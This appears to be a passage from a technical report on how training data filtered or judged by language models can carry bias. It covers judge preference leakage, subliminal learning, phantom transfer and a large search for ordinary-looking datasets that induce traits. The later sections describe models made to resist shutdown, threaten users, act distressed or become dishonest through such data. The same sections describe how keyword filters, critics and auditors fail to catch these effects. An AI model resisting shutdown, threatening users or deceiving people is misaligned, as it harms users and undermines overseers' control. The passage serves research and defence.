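The preference leakage score is calculated from two students, each paired with its own judge. For each student, the average of the two judges' win rates is subtracted from the win rate its own judge gives it, and the difference is divided by that average. The score is the mean of the two results. If each judge picks its own student 60% of the time and the other judge picks that student 40% of the time, the average win rate is 50%. Each student's result is then (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%, so the score is also 20%.

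| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only how much two judges differ, so it can't detect a bias they share. The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama therefore doesn't prove that either judge is fair. Two models from different companies can favor similar text, particularly if one company trained its model on text from the other company's model.

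For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied the relationship between teacher and judge.

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's responses | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

Several of their other results are unfavourable for training on filtered data. Students trained to reproduce responses, as students of filtered data are, showed far more leakage (23.6%) than students trained on the teacher's preferences between responses (5.2%). Leakage was highest in the smallest students, and higher in writing than in maths. Mixing in other data reduced leakage roughly in proportion, with no safe threshold.

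Style and format seem to account for much of the bias. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their distinctive style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting instead reduced it to 9.8%. The bias didn't seem to depend on the judges recognising their own students' responses, since they identified these no better than chance. A small trained classifier was 82.4% accurate at identifying which of the three students had written a response.

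Adjusting GPT-4's scores reduced its bias toward its own student, but revising its prompt did not. The researchers collected pairs of responses that humans had judged, in which one response came from a student of GPT-4. They calculated how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student and subtracted how often it wrongly preferred the other response. The difference was 17.8 points with the original prompt and 18.3 with the revised one. Adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3.

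A newer study looked for a related bias, judges favouring models from their own family, and found almost none. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 graded 216 military planning briefs by ten models. For each pair of judges, the study measured how much higher one judge scored its own family's models than the other judge did, then subtracted the gap between the two judges' scores for all other models. The results ranged from −0.029 to +0.005 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, so the largest differences went slightly against the judge's own family.

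These findings are compatible because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested judges on models from their own families, not on small students trained to imitate those models. Their judges also checked specific pass/fail requirements and gave no credit for style or formatting, while the judges in the leakage study chose the better response overall. Specific criteria probably leave less room for a judge's preferences. Judging whether a letter is warm leaves more room for them than checking its dates, so the planning briefs are weak evidence about scoring prose.

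WritingBench's critic learned from Claude's scores, while its students learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, so there is no direct route for leakage. AlpaGasus is more exposed to leakage because OpenAI models wrote the responses, filtered them and judged most of the results.

To check for leakage, a developer can have judges from several model families compare the student with a rival trained on another teacher's data. If judges favour the student whose teacher they are related to, their scores aren't reliable evidence of quality. The judges used to measure quality should be unrelated to the teacher and to the model that labelled the critic's training data. Even then, only human readers can detect a preference that all the judges share.

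### Traits that no criterion names

Some problems are not visible in any single training example. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that never mentions it. In one example, outlined in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats and wrote about them enthusiastically.

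The effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another group later reproduced it with Gemma 3 4B. But Cloud and colleagues didn't find it when the teacher and student had different base models. This is probably because the teacher's particular parameters leave slight patterns in the numbers, and training on those patterns moves a student towards the teacher only if the student started from nearly the same parameters.

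WritingBench's students don't share a base model with DeepSeek-R1, so this form of the effect shouldn't apply to them. It could apply when a developer uses one model as both teacher and student, as is common with rejection sampling. Judging by its title, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. If that is right, students trained in other ways may be safer.

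A critic does not protect against this, because a correct sequence of numbers satisfies any sensible criterion. Even a filter aimed at the trait can fail. In a later method called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden trait writes short answers to ordinary prompts. A keyword filter and a prompted judge remove every answer that mentions or hints at the trait, but students trained on the rest can still acquire it.

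In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched on a large scale for more data of this kind. They cite a case in which a set of business-skills examples made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and the problem came to light only after deployment. Before their search, researchers had only dozens of datasets with known side effects to study.

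They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. They then looked for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that would cause each behaviour. They used four search methods: one evolved descriptions of datasets over many generations, one trained a model to rewrite real examples, and two came from research on subliminal learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA on each candidate set and tested it on 75 to 96 prompts, most of which didn't mention the behaviour.

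The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets. The researchers kept the 6,575 that, according to a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, raised the behaviour above its normal rate. Another judge rated many of them to be as natural as real training data. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% also caused the side effect in all five of the other Qwen and Llama models tested. Unlike the original subliminal learning, these effects often transfer between model families. They transferred less often when they were hard to predict. Of the datasets whose effects all three auditor models failed to predict, 53% caused them in every model, compared with 84% of those the auditors predicted correctly.

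Reading the data helped people only modestly. In 63% of cases, twenty-one machine-learning researchers chose a behaviour that the dataset caused. Guessing would have been right half the time, because most datasets caused more than one behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86%, but this somewhat overstates how well it inferred behaviour from the data, because it often chose resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of these datasets caused. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, people scored 21%, GPT-5.6 Sol 57% and guessing 12.5%.

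Ye and colleagues searched for harmful data, so their results don't show how often ordinary data has such effects. Even after training, the behaviours were often rare, and some didn't return when the researchers trained on the same data again. A training set of 12,000 letters might also dilute the effect of 150 examples.

The experiment still shows that filtering can miss these side effects. A critic scores one example at a time, but the effects can come from many examples together, each of which would probably pass.

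Selection can even introduce a trait. One of the four search methods wrote no new text. It took an existing dataset and scored each response y to a prompt x by how much more probable it became when a model's instructions included the trait:

$$u = \log p(y \mid \text{trait}, x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

Keeping the highest-scoring examples was enough to cause four of the eight intended behaviours. A writing critic scores text for quality rather than for behaviours like these, but filtering by its scores could have a similar effect if they happen to correlate with one.

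A developer can check for this by testing the student on requests unlike its training data. For example, they could ask the letter-writing model about its own shutdown, criticise its work or request medical advice, then compare the answers with those from before training. Training one student on a random half of the data and another on the filtered half would help locate the cause. A change in both students points to the teacher's data, while a change only in the filtered student points to the selection. These tests can miss behaviour the developer didn't think to try, so a strong model could also read samples of the training data and suggest side effects to test for.
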